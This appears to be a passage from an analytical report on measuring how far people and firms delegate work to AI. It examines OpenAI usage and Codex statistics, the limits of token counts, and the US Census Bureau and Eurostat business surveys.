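The noise is no smaller for small groups than for large ones, so it distorts small counts most. An error of 20 messages would hardly alter a count of 50,000 but would change a count of 200 by 10%. Sampling also adds error. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points either way with 100,000 messages and about 3 points with 1,000. The worldwide monthly series should be precise enough to show trends, to the extent that the classifier is right, but a small change in one US state's mix of topics may be only noise.

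A more serious gap for studying delegation is that the files in the first edition contained only shares and ranks, with no totals. A researcher using only those files would see "doing" messages fall as a share of messages during the first year, but could not tell that their number had risen about fourfold.

In its commentary *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task. The count of kinds of task, like Anthropic's count of tasks performed with Claude, is cumulative. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. In another commentary, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI warned that its consumer data understate use at work and in education because they leave out Codex and the institutional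 plans.

OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 ChatGPT messages from US users and found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks that belong to a different occupation from the user's own. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the figure was 43.5%. OpenAI's examples include a salesperson exploring customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. OpenAI describes this as an expansion of what workers can do, which is true for the salesperson. But the analyst no longer hears about the question and can't object that the data don't support the conclusion, and usage logs would not show that loss.

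### Companies that use the most

OpenAI publishes data on business use separately, in *Enterprise signals*, which covers the period up to June 2026. Each month OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In June, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

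OpenAI interprets this as a group of leading companies pulling away from the rest. The figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because OpenAI regroups the companies every month and picks the leaders by the same quantity it then compares. The gap could widen even if no company stayed ahead, for example if a different set of companies ran a huge programming project each month. The size of the gap still suggests that heavy use of agents is concentrated in a minority of firms.

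Frontier firms also use plugins more, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugin use is more informative about delegation than token counts, because an agent that can open the customer database can do things that a chatbot can only describe. Data on what the plugins let the agent change, and whether a person had to approve the changes, would be even more informative.

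Between February and June, the number of weekly enterprise users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal departments and 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI does not give the starting numbers alongside these multiples, so the multiples don't show which group added more users. For example, if legal departments grew from 10 users to 1,080 and engineering grew from 10,000 to 50,000, engineering would account for 97% of the new users in the two groups.

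The ranking of industries also depends on the product and the measure, and OpenAI says there is no single leaderboard. Arts, entertainment and recreation ranked first for ChatGPT adoption, manufacturing for the intensity of ChatGPT use, and professional and scientific services for Codex adoption.

### The Codex study

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, and by June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users, according to company figures in Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Codex can read files, run commands and change documents or software, so a request to it is more likely than a message to ChatGPT to be delegation in the full sense. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff. The last two rows of the table cover only people who used Codex.

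| June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a stored set of instructions ("skill") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex accounts for a much larger share of tokens than of users because the few individuals who use it use it a great deal. Which product people use is also only a rough guide to whether they are delegating, since some evidently chat with Codex and some hand tasks to ChatGPT. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called on an outside tool, such as a browser or a program.

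*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request in May 2026 that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests of more than an hour, up from 35.4% in December 2025, and 25.6% for requests of more than eight hours, up from 2.1%.

The researchers took a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They gave the transcripts to gpt-5-mini and instructed it to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need to do these tasks without AI, excluding waiting time. They did not time anyone doing the tasks. The results cover only individuals, although businesses and OpenAI's own staff are heavier users.

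They also cover few individuals, since fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days. If the sample is typical of these Codex users, fewer than three in every thousand individual users of OpenAI's products made an eight-hour request in the month.

The figures describe each person's largest request in the month, and they rise when people simply use Codex more. If every request has the same probability *p* of exceeding a threshold, and a user makes *n* requests in a month, then:

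*share of users with at least one such request = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1%, the share is just under 10% at ten requests a month and 26% at thirty, even though the typical request is no harder. In this simple model, the whole rise at the one-hour threshold could have come from people making 2.8 times as many requests in May as in December, which is quite plausible for a fast-improving product. At the eight-hour threshold, they would have needed to make about 14 times as many, which is much less plausible. The eight-hour figure is therefore better evidence that people have begun to hand over larger tasks, even though it is the smallest figure and sounds the most speculative.

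That conclusion depends on the model's ability to recognise an eight-hour task. To test this ability, Johnston and colleagues had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and of 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. At a correlation of 0.65, one measure accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other, so the model's estimates can separate easy problems from hard ones but are often wrong for those in between.

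Correlation also does not test whether the estimates are right on average. If the model doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but many five-hour tasks would be counted as longer than eight hours. The model did give longer times than the fastest solvers took, partly, the researchers say, because the solvers were competitive programmers. A self-contained puzzle is also very different from a day spent reorganising a company's billing software. OpenAI says in a footnote that the thresholds are "directional rather than exact". This seems right, and the trend is more trustworthy than the levels.

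The estimates concern the work people requested, which Codex may have failed to complete. In *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Axios described the 70.2% as users who made a request estimated to *save* more than an hour of human work, but the estimates don't measure time saved. A user might also have asked for something he would never have paid a person to do, such as an app for cataloguing his record collection. In that case, Codex would have done a day's work without saving anyone time.

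Johnston and colleagues' figures for running time don't depend on such estimates, and they are more informative about supervision. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible because several agents run at once. Someone awake for 16 hours and watching one agent at a time would see less than a quarter of that. She can't follow every step, so she has to control the agents through the instructions she gives beforehand and the checks she makes afterwards. She might still check everything that matters, since reading a finished result is quicker than watching an agent produce it. Most Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

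OpenAI's staff are an extreme case because they face no limits on use, they get training, and some of them build the product. Johnston and colleagues present them as an example of how people elsewhere may use agents once obstacles such as usage limits and lack of training are gone. This may be right for software companies, but it is more doubtful for hospitals and courts, where laws also restrict who may make a decision.

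### How 85% and 99.8% can both be right

OpenAI reports that Codex accounts for more than 85% of output tokens "for the average OpenAI worker" and 99.8% of all output tokens at the company. The first figure averages each worker's share, while the second pools all workers' tokens, so heavy users count for more. Suppose one worker generates 100 tokens, 70 of them with Codex, and another generates 100,000, all with Codex. The average of their Codex shares is 85%, but Codex accounts for about 99.97% of their combined tokens.

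| | Codex tokens | All tokens | Codex share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Second worker | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| Average of the two workers' shares | | | 85% |
| All tokens pooled | 100,070 | 100,100 | 99.97% |

The average of the shares weights every worker equally, whereas the pooled share weights every token equally and so depends almost entirely on the second worker. If the first worker stopped using Codex, the average would drop from 85% to 50%, but the pooled share would still be 99.9%.

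Outside OpenAI, the two measures differ widely. Among engineers on business plans, Codex produced 26.8% of the average person's output tokens but 88.3% of the group's total. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Most of the gap arises because many people had not used Codex at all, while its users generated far more tokens than their colleagues.

*Enterprise signals* reports that Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. This is a share of all their tokens pooled together, so it doesn't describe the typical employee. In the Codex study, fewer than one in five people on business plans had used Codex at all in the previous four weeks. The average across users is a better guide to how many people delegate work to agents, and the share of people who use an agent at all is better still.

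### Why tokens measure neither value nor authority

Developers find token counts attractive because their systems record them automatically and because the counts capture heavy use that a count of users would miss. But more tokens don't necessarily mean more valuable output, since an agent that tries a repair, fails the test and tries again generates more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. OpenAI concedes that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little, though it still treats token volume as a useful proxy for how much work employees ask AI to take on.

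The growth in token use shows the limits of that proxy. By June 2026 the median lawyer at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The lawyers are unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth to several causes, including the move from chat to agents. Agents produce a lot of text while working toward an answer, so a change of product can multiply the tokens used for the same task.

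The authority given to an AI system has even less to do with the length of its output. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide home loan applications by answering each with "approve" or "refuse". A thousand decisions might take a few thousand tokens. A programmer at the same bank could have an agent generate a million tokens of test code and then delete it unread. Measured in tokens, nearly all of the bank's delegation would come from the programmer.

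To measure an agent's authority, a developer would have to record what the agent was allowed to do without approval, what it did, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Some of this information already exists, because systems log actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Johnston and colleagues suggest that future studies track the complexity of delegated tasks, running time, the reuse of workflows, the number of agents at work and what they produce. All of these would measure how much people delegate better than tokens do, but none covers permissions, so they would still miss the bank's loan system.

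### Who has checked the figures

The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which has a direct financial interest in promoting the product. All six authors worked for the company, two of them as paid contractors who also hold university posts. That does not make the figures wrong, and several are unfavorable to Codex, such as the tiny share of individuals who use it. But no outsider has verified them. The Codex study's 63.3% closely matches the 64% in *Enterprise signals*, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures come from OpenAI's records.

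Outsiders can check part of the method. OpenAI has published the main instructions for most of its classifiers, though not the one for user satisfaction, and Chatterji and colleagues released 100,000 WildChat messages with their classifiers' labels. Researchers can read those messages and decide whether they agree with labels such as "asking" and "doing". They can't check whether OpenAI drew its ChatGPT sample properly, or whether the classifiers work as well on private conversations as on public ones, because OpenAI doesn't share the ChatGPT messages.

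### What other developers publish

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, has released two studies of its agents. As Johnston and colleagues summarise them, the first found that early users of an agent that operates a web browser gave it a wide variety of tasks, including study, shopping, travel and careers. The second compared Perplexity's search product with its more autonomous Computer product on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work and cut the time to completion, and people used it to attempt things they had not attempted before. Matching the tasks removes one obvious reason why the two products' results might differ, a control the Codex figures lack, and makes this a better comparison than most in the field.

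*Working with AI*, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, maps chatbot conversations onto O\*NET's work activities, as Chatterji and colleagues later did for ChatGPT. Google has announced how many tokens its services process in a month, and OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models, ranks those models by tokens processed. These totals show where the traffic goes but can't show how much of it is delegation, for the reasons given above.

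Publication is voluntary everywhere, so the available data lean towards companies that expect the results to reflect well on them, and towards programming, where agents are most common and their output is easiest to study. One study cited by Johnston and colleagues used data from an AI-assisted programming platform and found that agents shift developers' effort from typing code to delegating it. Another source, the SWE-chat dataset, collects real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers, in which users often corrected the agents. A count of delegated tasks or output tokens would treat those corrections as more AI use, even though they are among the few direct signs in any of these data that a person was still directing the work.

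## The US Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they use AI from any supplier. Its data therefore include businesses that a developer's records leave out because they use a competitor's product or no AI at all. The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a short questionnaire about sales, staff, prices and demand, to which the Bureau added AI in autumn 2023. The survey is good evidence about adoption in business, although the Bureau has changed the wording twice in a year. Over the winter of 2025–26, the Bureau also asked whether AI had taken over tasks from employees, which is the survey's closest measure of delegation.

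### Who answers

The sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six panels of roughly 200,000, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau surveys one panel at a time, so it gets new data every two weeks but each business fills in the form only once every 12 weeks. After a year, the Bureau draws a new sample. It describes the survey as experimental.

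The survey represents all US businesses with employees, except farms. It excludes self-employed people without staff, so it would miss a freelance translator who now runs every job through Claude, or an illustrator who has lost half her commissions to image generators. It also excludes government bodies, so it wouldn't show if a benefits office let an AI system decide claims. The exclusion of government is the more serious gap for the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which concerns the state as well as the economy.

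Only about one in ten businesses responds to the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. With that many responses, the sampling error on a national figure is around half a percentage point, but the businesses that don't respond could cause a much larger error. For example, if 18% of the businesses that respond use AI and 25% of the rest do, the true rate is just over 24%. Statisticians can adjust for known differences, such as size and industry, but they can't easily adjust for the possibility that managers too busy to respond are also too busy to try AI.

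One person answers for the whole company, including all its US locations. In late 2025, 10 or 11% of respondents chose "do not know". The Bureau includes these respondents in the total when it calculates the share of firms that use AI, so each "do not know" from a firm that does use AI slightly lowers the published rate.

Most responses come from small firms, as expected in a survey of firms. Allen calculates that about 90% come from firms with fewer than 50 employees and 2.2% from firms with 250 or more, although those large firms employ 56% of workers. Only about 440 large firms respond in a typical round, so the margin of error on their adoption rate is roughly plus or minus three percentage points.

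In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart and claimed in its title that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. The blogger Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, describes the line as peaking at around 14% in July and slipping to about 12%. Each point averaged six survey rounds, which reduces chance error. But the Bureau had started a new sample on 14 July (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*), so the line turned down just as a different set of large firms began to answer. The dip may have been real, but it was weak evidence of a trend. By October 2026 the average for large firms had reached 40.7%, although the survey question was broader by then.

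### The change of November 2025

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" From 17 November, it replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" but kept the examples that followed, such as machine learning and voice recognition.

Allen explains that the Bureau wanted the old question to capture significant use, and asking about production seemed likely to exclude minor uses such as an occasional email drafted with a chatbot. The Bureau found through cognitive testing that the wording also excluded many important uses. In these tests, interviewers ask people how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. The Bureau ran two rounds while preparing its new AI questions, ending on 20 June 2025, according to its request for approval of the new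 content, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025).

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of its interviews with respondents. Some did not think of their business as producing goods or services and assumed the question did not apply to them. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. A plumbing company that uses AI to follow up on unpaid invoices could truthfully have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one.

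The measured rate jumped from about 10% at the end of the old series to an average of about 18% over the first four rounds of the new one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Individual rounds that winter were as low as 17%. The old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, so growth at that pace would explain perhaps one point of the jump. The yearly change of sample explains none of it, because the Bureau used the same sample from July 2025 to July 2026. Almost all of the rest presumably comes from the change in wording. The exact contribution of each can't be calculated, because the federal government shut down from 1 October to 13 November and the Bureau collected no data in the weeks just before the switch.

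Multiplying every old figure by 1.8 to correct for the break would produce errors for individual industries, because the proportional jump differed between them. Among the five large industries Allen compared, it was smallest in professional services and largest in manufacturing. The first two columns below follow from the increases he reports.

| Industry | Old question | New question | Old figure × 1.8 |
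|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | About 23% | About 33% | About 41% |
| Manufacturing | About 5% | About 12% | About 8% |

The pattern fits what the interviewers heard. A consultancy that writes its reports with AI is using it to produce its service, so it could answer yes to either question. A factory is more likely to use AI in its sales office than on its production line, and the old question did not cover that use.

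### A better question or a longer record

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, publishes its own index of business AI adoption based on what companies pay for. Its lead economist had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low, and he supports the change. He argues that finance, sales and customer service are exposed to automation but most people don't think of them as production, so a question about production misses the jobs where AI is already changing the work. The Bureau's later data support his argument, showing that AI use is most common in sales and marketing and that production is among the areas where it is least common.

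He also spoke to an unnamed Census economist who worked on the survey and opposed the change. The economist objected that the Bureau would have to start again and would lose the ability to track the rise from 2023 to 2025. Ramp concedes this and writes that a new question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. That seems too strong, because the old series still measures growth under the old question, such as the 68% increase in the year to September 2025. But nobody can now use the survey to tell whether adoption sped up or slowed down between 2025 and 2026, which makes it harder to test a hypothesis about gradual change.

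The Bureau could have improved the question and kept most of the continuity with its earlier data. If it had kept the old wording for a quarter of each panel for a few months, about 5,000 businesses per round would have answered it, enough to estimate the old rate to within about a percentage point. The published series has no such overlap, and most of the damage came from switching all at once. On balance the change was still right, because many respondents misunderstood the old question and a long record of their answers would have become less useful every year.

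Ramp estimated business AI use at 46.6% for December 2025, more than twice the Bureau's estimate. The two figures describe different populations, and companies that buy modern spending software are probably keener on new technology than the average business. Ramp's method also misses free tools, which the Bureau's includes. The old official figure was too low, but that doesn't mean the Bureau should have arrived at Ramp's figure.

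### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that adoption under the new question stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. In the latest of those rounds, 19.8% of all firms reported using AI, compared with 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Use had risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones.

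The national figure reached 24.6% in the round of 5 to 18 October 2026. It had risen almost five points in less than six months, faster than at any earlier time in the new series, though a new sample was due at the end of July and some of the rise may reflect different firms. In Willison's averages for October, firms with five to nine employees had the lowest rate, at 21.1%, compared with 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, so AI use does not rise steadily with firm size. One reason, Allen suggests, is that young firms tend to be both small and active users of AI.

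The newest release found covers 19 October to 1 November 2026, and the wording had changed again. On 29 September, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the name but not, for now, the legal definition. The Bureau therefore asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and added that the old name was AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the results.

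| Answer | 5 to 18 October, "AI" | 19 October to 1 November, "SI" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

If response was near its usual level, the small fall in "yes" is within chance error, but the 4.3-point rise in "do not know" is far outside it. The Bureau has not explained the rise, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused it. The name is the obvious possible explanation, because "superintelligence" in the technology industry usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people, and a shop owner who uses a chatbot for product descriptions might be unsure whether she has one. But the list of examples has also changed since November 2025 and now includes marketing, coding and pricing, which could remind some respondents of uses they had forgotten.

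Whatever the cause, the headline figure has become harder to interpret. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% in the earlier round to 28.1% in the later one. When uncertain firms are included in the total, the share fell slightly over the same two weeks.

### What the AI supplement found

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement to its survey with questions about how businesses use AI. This period covered one full cycle of the six panels, so each business had one chance to answer. The Bureau had run one earlier supplement of this kind, in the winter of 2023–24. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of about 117,000 businesses to the newer supplement.

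In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% weighted by employment. Another 4% expected to start within six months, which would bring the total to 22%. Firms' forecasts have been fairly accurate. Allen notes that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate had reached that level by the end of June.

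Among firms that use AI, 57% reported using it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed, which range from production to legal compliance. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). The number of functions measures how widely a firm uses AI, but not how much work AI does in each. A firm that uses AI in three functions could still depend on it heavily if AI handles all of its customer service.

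The Bureau also asked whether employees used AI to help with their work. They did in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Bonney and colleagues conclude that some employees use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt AI without employees using it in their tasks. For example, a company might run fraud-detection software that none of its employees use directly.

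The gap between 18% and 23% implies that in at least five of every hundred firms, employees use AI although the firm has reported none in its functions. Part of the gap may arise because the main question covers two weeks and the one about employees covers six months. But the finding matters for delegation because when a receptionist starts answering complaints with ChatGPT on her own initiative, her employer has handed over some customer service to AI without anyone in charge deciding to. The true share is probably higher than 23%, since managers can report only the use they know about.

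The tasks are mostly clerical. Among firms whose employees use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two thirds of these firms used it for three tasks or fewer.

### Tasks replaced and jobs lost

Of the firms that use AI, 91% reported using it to augment tasks, meaning that it helped with work an employee still did, and 66% said they used it only this way, not to replace tasks or do new ones. At most 34% of users therefore had AI take over any task from an employee. Among firms that did replace tasks, 71% described the number as small, so at most about 10% of users, or fewer than 2% of all firms, had handed over a moderate or large number of tasks.

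The first supplement produced similar results with a different set of users. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, an earlier paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that about 27% of AI-using firms had replaced worker tasks and about 5% had seen employment increase or decrease. Firms then expected the share replacing tasks to rise to nearly 35% in the near future. The newer upper bound of 34% suggests that the share did not exceed that level, but the comparison is rough because the wording changed between the two supplements.

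Just 2% of firms reported a decrease in employment because of AI. The Bureau asked only firms that used AI, so this probably means 2% of users, which would be fewer than one in 200 of all firms. The figure counts firms rather than jobs, so a warehouse company that cut 3,000 posts and a café that let one bookkeeper go each count once. It also leaves out firms that stopped hiring junior staff without reducing their headcount, and firms that cut jobs after losing business to a competitor with AI, if they attributed the cuts to the competitor rather than to AI.

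Bonney and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how two things vary together while holding other measured things constant. Firms that used AI in more functions and in more employee tasks, and that made more changes to accommodate it (such as training staff or buying software), tended to report better performance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that employment decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and at firms that had made more of these changes. The number of employee tasks in which AI helped had no significant link to employment decreases after accounting for the other two factors.

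This division suggests that a company that redesigns its departments around AI is in a different position from one whose staff use chatbots at their desks. But the regression can't establish that the redesign caused the job losses, because each business answered the supplement only once and can't be compared before and after. A retailer in trouble may cut costs, dismiss staff and install AI in five departments as part of one plan, in which case the trouble caused both the job losses and the use of AI. Or it may lose staff first and bring in AI to do their work.

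The lack of a link between employees' use of AI and job losses needs the same caution, because employee use could still be an early step towards those losses. For example, staff at a law firm might begin using AI to review contracts. The partners might then see how well it works, buy a dedicated system, reorganise the department and dismiss four paralegals. A regression that holds functions and investment constant would link the dismissals to the reorganisation and not to the staff's earlier use of AI, even though that use started the process. The numbers are also small. If 2% refers to AI users, that is about 400 firms in the sample.

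The association between wide use of AI and good performance is consistent with the successful early stage of gradual disempowerment, but it would also appear if prosperous firms had more money to spend on software.

### How close the questions come to delegation

The central question in the supplement to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) is what the business used AI to do in the last six months. Respondents could tick any of three answers or "none of the above". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

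| Answer offered | An example that would fit |
|---|---|
| "Perform a task previously done by an employee" | AI answers the booking emails that a hotel receptionist used to answer |
| "Supplement or enhance a task performed by an employee" | The receptionist answers them with drafts written by AI |
| "Introduce a new task not previously done by an employee" | AI answers emails at three in the morning, when nobody used to |

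The Census Bureau then asked firms that chose the top answer whether a small, moderate or large number of tasks "previously done by employees were instead performed by" AI.

The top answer comes close to measuring delegation, and it improves on the developers' measures in one respect, because the Bureau asks about work that an employee used to do. Anthropic can observe that a user handed over a task in a conversation, but it can't tell whether anyone ever did that task for a living. A tourist's menu translation, for example, wouldn't count in the Bureau's survey. Anthropic's automation share can't be compared with the Bureau's 66%, because the first is a percentage of conversations and the second is a percentage of firms.

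The answer still covers some cases that aren't delegation and misses others that are. A manager could tick it when AI writes a hotel's emails but the receptionist reads every one before it goes out. A new restaurant that has always used AI to take its phone bookings has delegated the whole job, but it belongs under new tasks because no employee ever did that job. The answer also misses work that AI took over from an outside accountant or advertising agency, since they weren't employees of the business.

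"A small number" also doesn't define what counts as one task. A bank that hands its loan decisions to AI and a bank that hands over its meeting minutes have each replaced one task. The Bureau also asks whether AI took over operations from existing software or equipment, which helps to distinguish replacing people from replacing machines. But replacing machines can also affect who is in control. If a lender swaps a scoring formula that its staff understood for an AI model that they don't, AI hasn't replaced a human task, but nobody at the lender may be able to explain a refusal or overrule it with confidence any more.

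The questionnaire collects almost no information about whether people or AI systems make decisions. The Bureau's definition of AI lists decision-making first among the abilities AI systems imitate, and its list of applications includes "decision making systems", but none of the questions that follow is about a decision. Respondents don't report whether a person approves what the AI produces, whether anyone could reverse it, or whether staff have ever rejected its advice. The 45% of AI-using businesses with AI in strategy and business development could therefore include both a baker who asked a chatbot for the names of nearby cafés and a retail chain that closes branches based solely on a model's output.

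If the hospital whose AI shortlisted five of 400 applicants were private, it would report using AI in human resources. Its manager would most likely tick "supplement or enhance", since a panel of people still chooses whom to hire. If the hospital used AI for nothing else, it would be among the 66% of firms that use AI only to augment work.

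## European business surveys and worker surveys: why the figures disagree

In surveys from 2025, the rate of AI adoption was either 18% or 78% in American business, and either 20% or about 70% in European business. Statistical offices or central banks produced all four figures. The figures disagree partly because the surveys count different things and partly because their questions prompt people's memories differently, but much of the disagreement remains unexplained. The bigger problem for studying delegation is that only one item in Eurostat's survey comes close to measuring it, and that item doesn't distinguish handing work to AI from taking advice from it.

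### Eurostat's yearly survey

Eurostat coordinates a yearly survey of how firms with ten or more employees use information technology. National statistical offices use a common questionnaire, so results from different countries are easier to compare than results from unrelated surveys.

The questionnaire asks about specific technologies rather than leaving respondents to decide what counts as AI. Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2025* (2025), an English version of the form, lists eight technologies and asks for a yes or no to each. They include software that analyses text, recognises speech or generates pictures, as well as self-driving machines and machine learning for data analysis. A firm that answers yes to any of the eight counts as an AI user. Firms that use AI are then asked which of seven purposes they use it for, from marketing to logistics.

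A list like this probably produces more yes answers than a general question. The manager of a garden centre might say her business doesn't use AI, then see "speech recognition" and remember the software that transcribes her phone messages. The European question is also in the present tense with no time limit, whereas the US Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks. A tool that a firm uses once a quarter would count in Europe but usually not in the United States.

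| Year | EU firms that use AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.0% |

The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the full series, which hardly changed between 2021 and 2023 and then rose to about two and a half times its 2023 level by 2025. Countries differ widely, with adoption in 2025 at 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Industries differ even more, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, with more than 60% of firms using AI in information and communication and generally fewer than 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants.

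Eurostat had apparently not published an EU figure for 2026 by 4 December 2026, but several national offices had published theirs. The table combines results from Finland (Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026), Austria (News.at's *Nutzung von KI steigt in Österreichs Firmen rasant*), Germany (Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*) and Bulgaria (Vesti.bg's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, BgGPT*).

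| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| Austria | 30% | 48% | 18 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 11 |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | 17.2% | 8.7 |

If the EU as a whole gained as many points as Germany, its figure for 2026 would be about 31%, but four countries are weak evidence for that guess. The table can also support opposite conclusions about the same data. Bulgaria had the fastest proportional growth, with its rate doubling, but its gap with Finland widened from 29 points to 38.

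According to Eurostat's description of its methods, the survey has not covered banking and insurance since 2014. Delegation to AI could matter a great deal in these industries, because lenders and insurers make many similar decisions about people that are obvious candidates for it, such as whom to lend to and which claims to pay.

On the other hand, the survey covers firms that considered AI but did not use it, which developers' usage logs can't show. In Germany, 18% of the firms that don't use AI had considered it, or roughly 11% of all firms. Of those, 65% cited a lack of knowledge as a reason for not using it, 61% data protection and 27% ethical considerations. So about 3% of all German firms considered AI and gave ethical considerations as a reason for not using it. That share is small, but testing whether society resists AI, as Jedlička expects, requires figures of this kind. The questionnaire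 does not separate firms that tried AI and gave it up from firms that never used it.

### Automating work or advising on it

The item closest to delegation is one of the eight listed technologies, "AI Technologies automating different workflows or assisting in decision making". Its only example is "AI based software robotic process automation", which means software that carries out routine office steps, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounts system.

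Results for the workflow item are hard to find. TechRound, a technology news site, reported that 3% of EU firms used this type of AI in 2023, more than any other type. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces the 2024 results, in which the three most common technologies were text analysis, language generation and speech recognition. Speech recognition was third at 4.8%, so the workflow item can't have been higher than that. For 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, shows that 6.2% of Irish firms said yes to the item and 20.2% used any AI, which means just under a third of Irish firms with AI said yes to it.

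It is unclear what kind of AI use the companies that answered yes were reporting. Suppose a courier company lets AI assign every parcel to a driver, and nobody looks at the assignments. At a rival company, the director reads an AI forecast of demand before she decides whether to lease more vans. Both companies would answer yes, although the first has handed AI a task and the many small decisions in it, and the director of the second still makes her own decision with AI as an added source of advice.

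The merged figure counts firms that use AI to automate work together with firms that use it for advice, so it could stay the same while delegation grew quickly. For example, 6 firms in 100 might tick the box one year, with one automating work and five taking advice. If five automate work and one takes advice the next year, the published figure is still 6%, although five times as many firms have delegated work to AI.

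The wording is defensible in a list of technologies, because the same software can often do either job. A model that predicts late payments can send the reminders itself or show a clerk whom to call. But the statistic then describes what software a firm has bought, not what the firm lets the software do. Ireland's form for the following year, CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), also combines the two uses, so the 2026 results will probably have the same ambiguity.

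The ambiguity could also affect research that uses the data. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the business association Eurochambres, found that image recognition and "AI-based process automation" were the technologies with the most significant links to higher labour productivity. If the latter is Eurostat's merged item, as its name suggests, the gain might come from better-informed managers as easily as from automated work.

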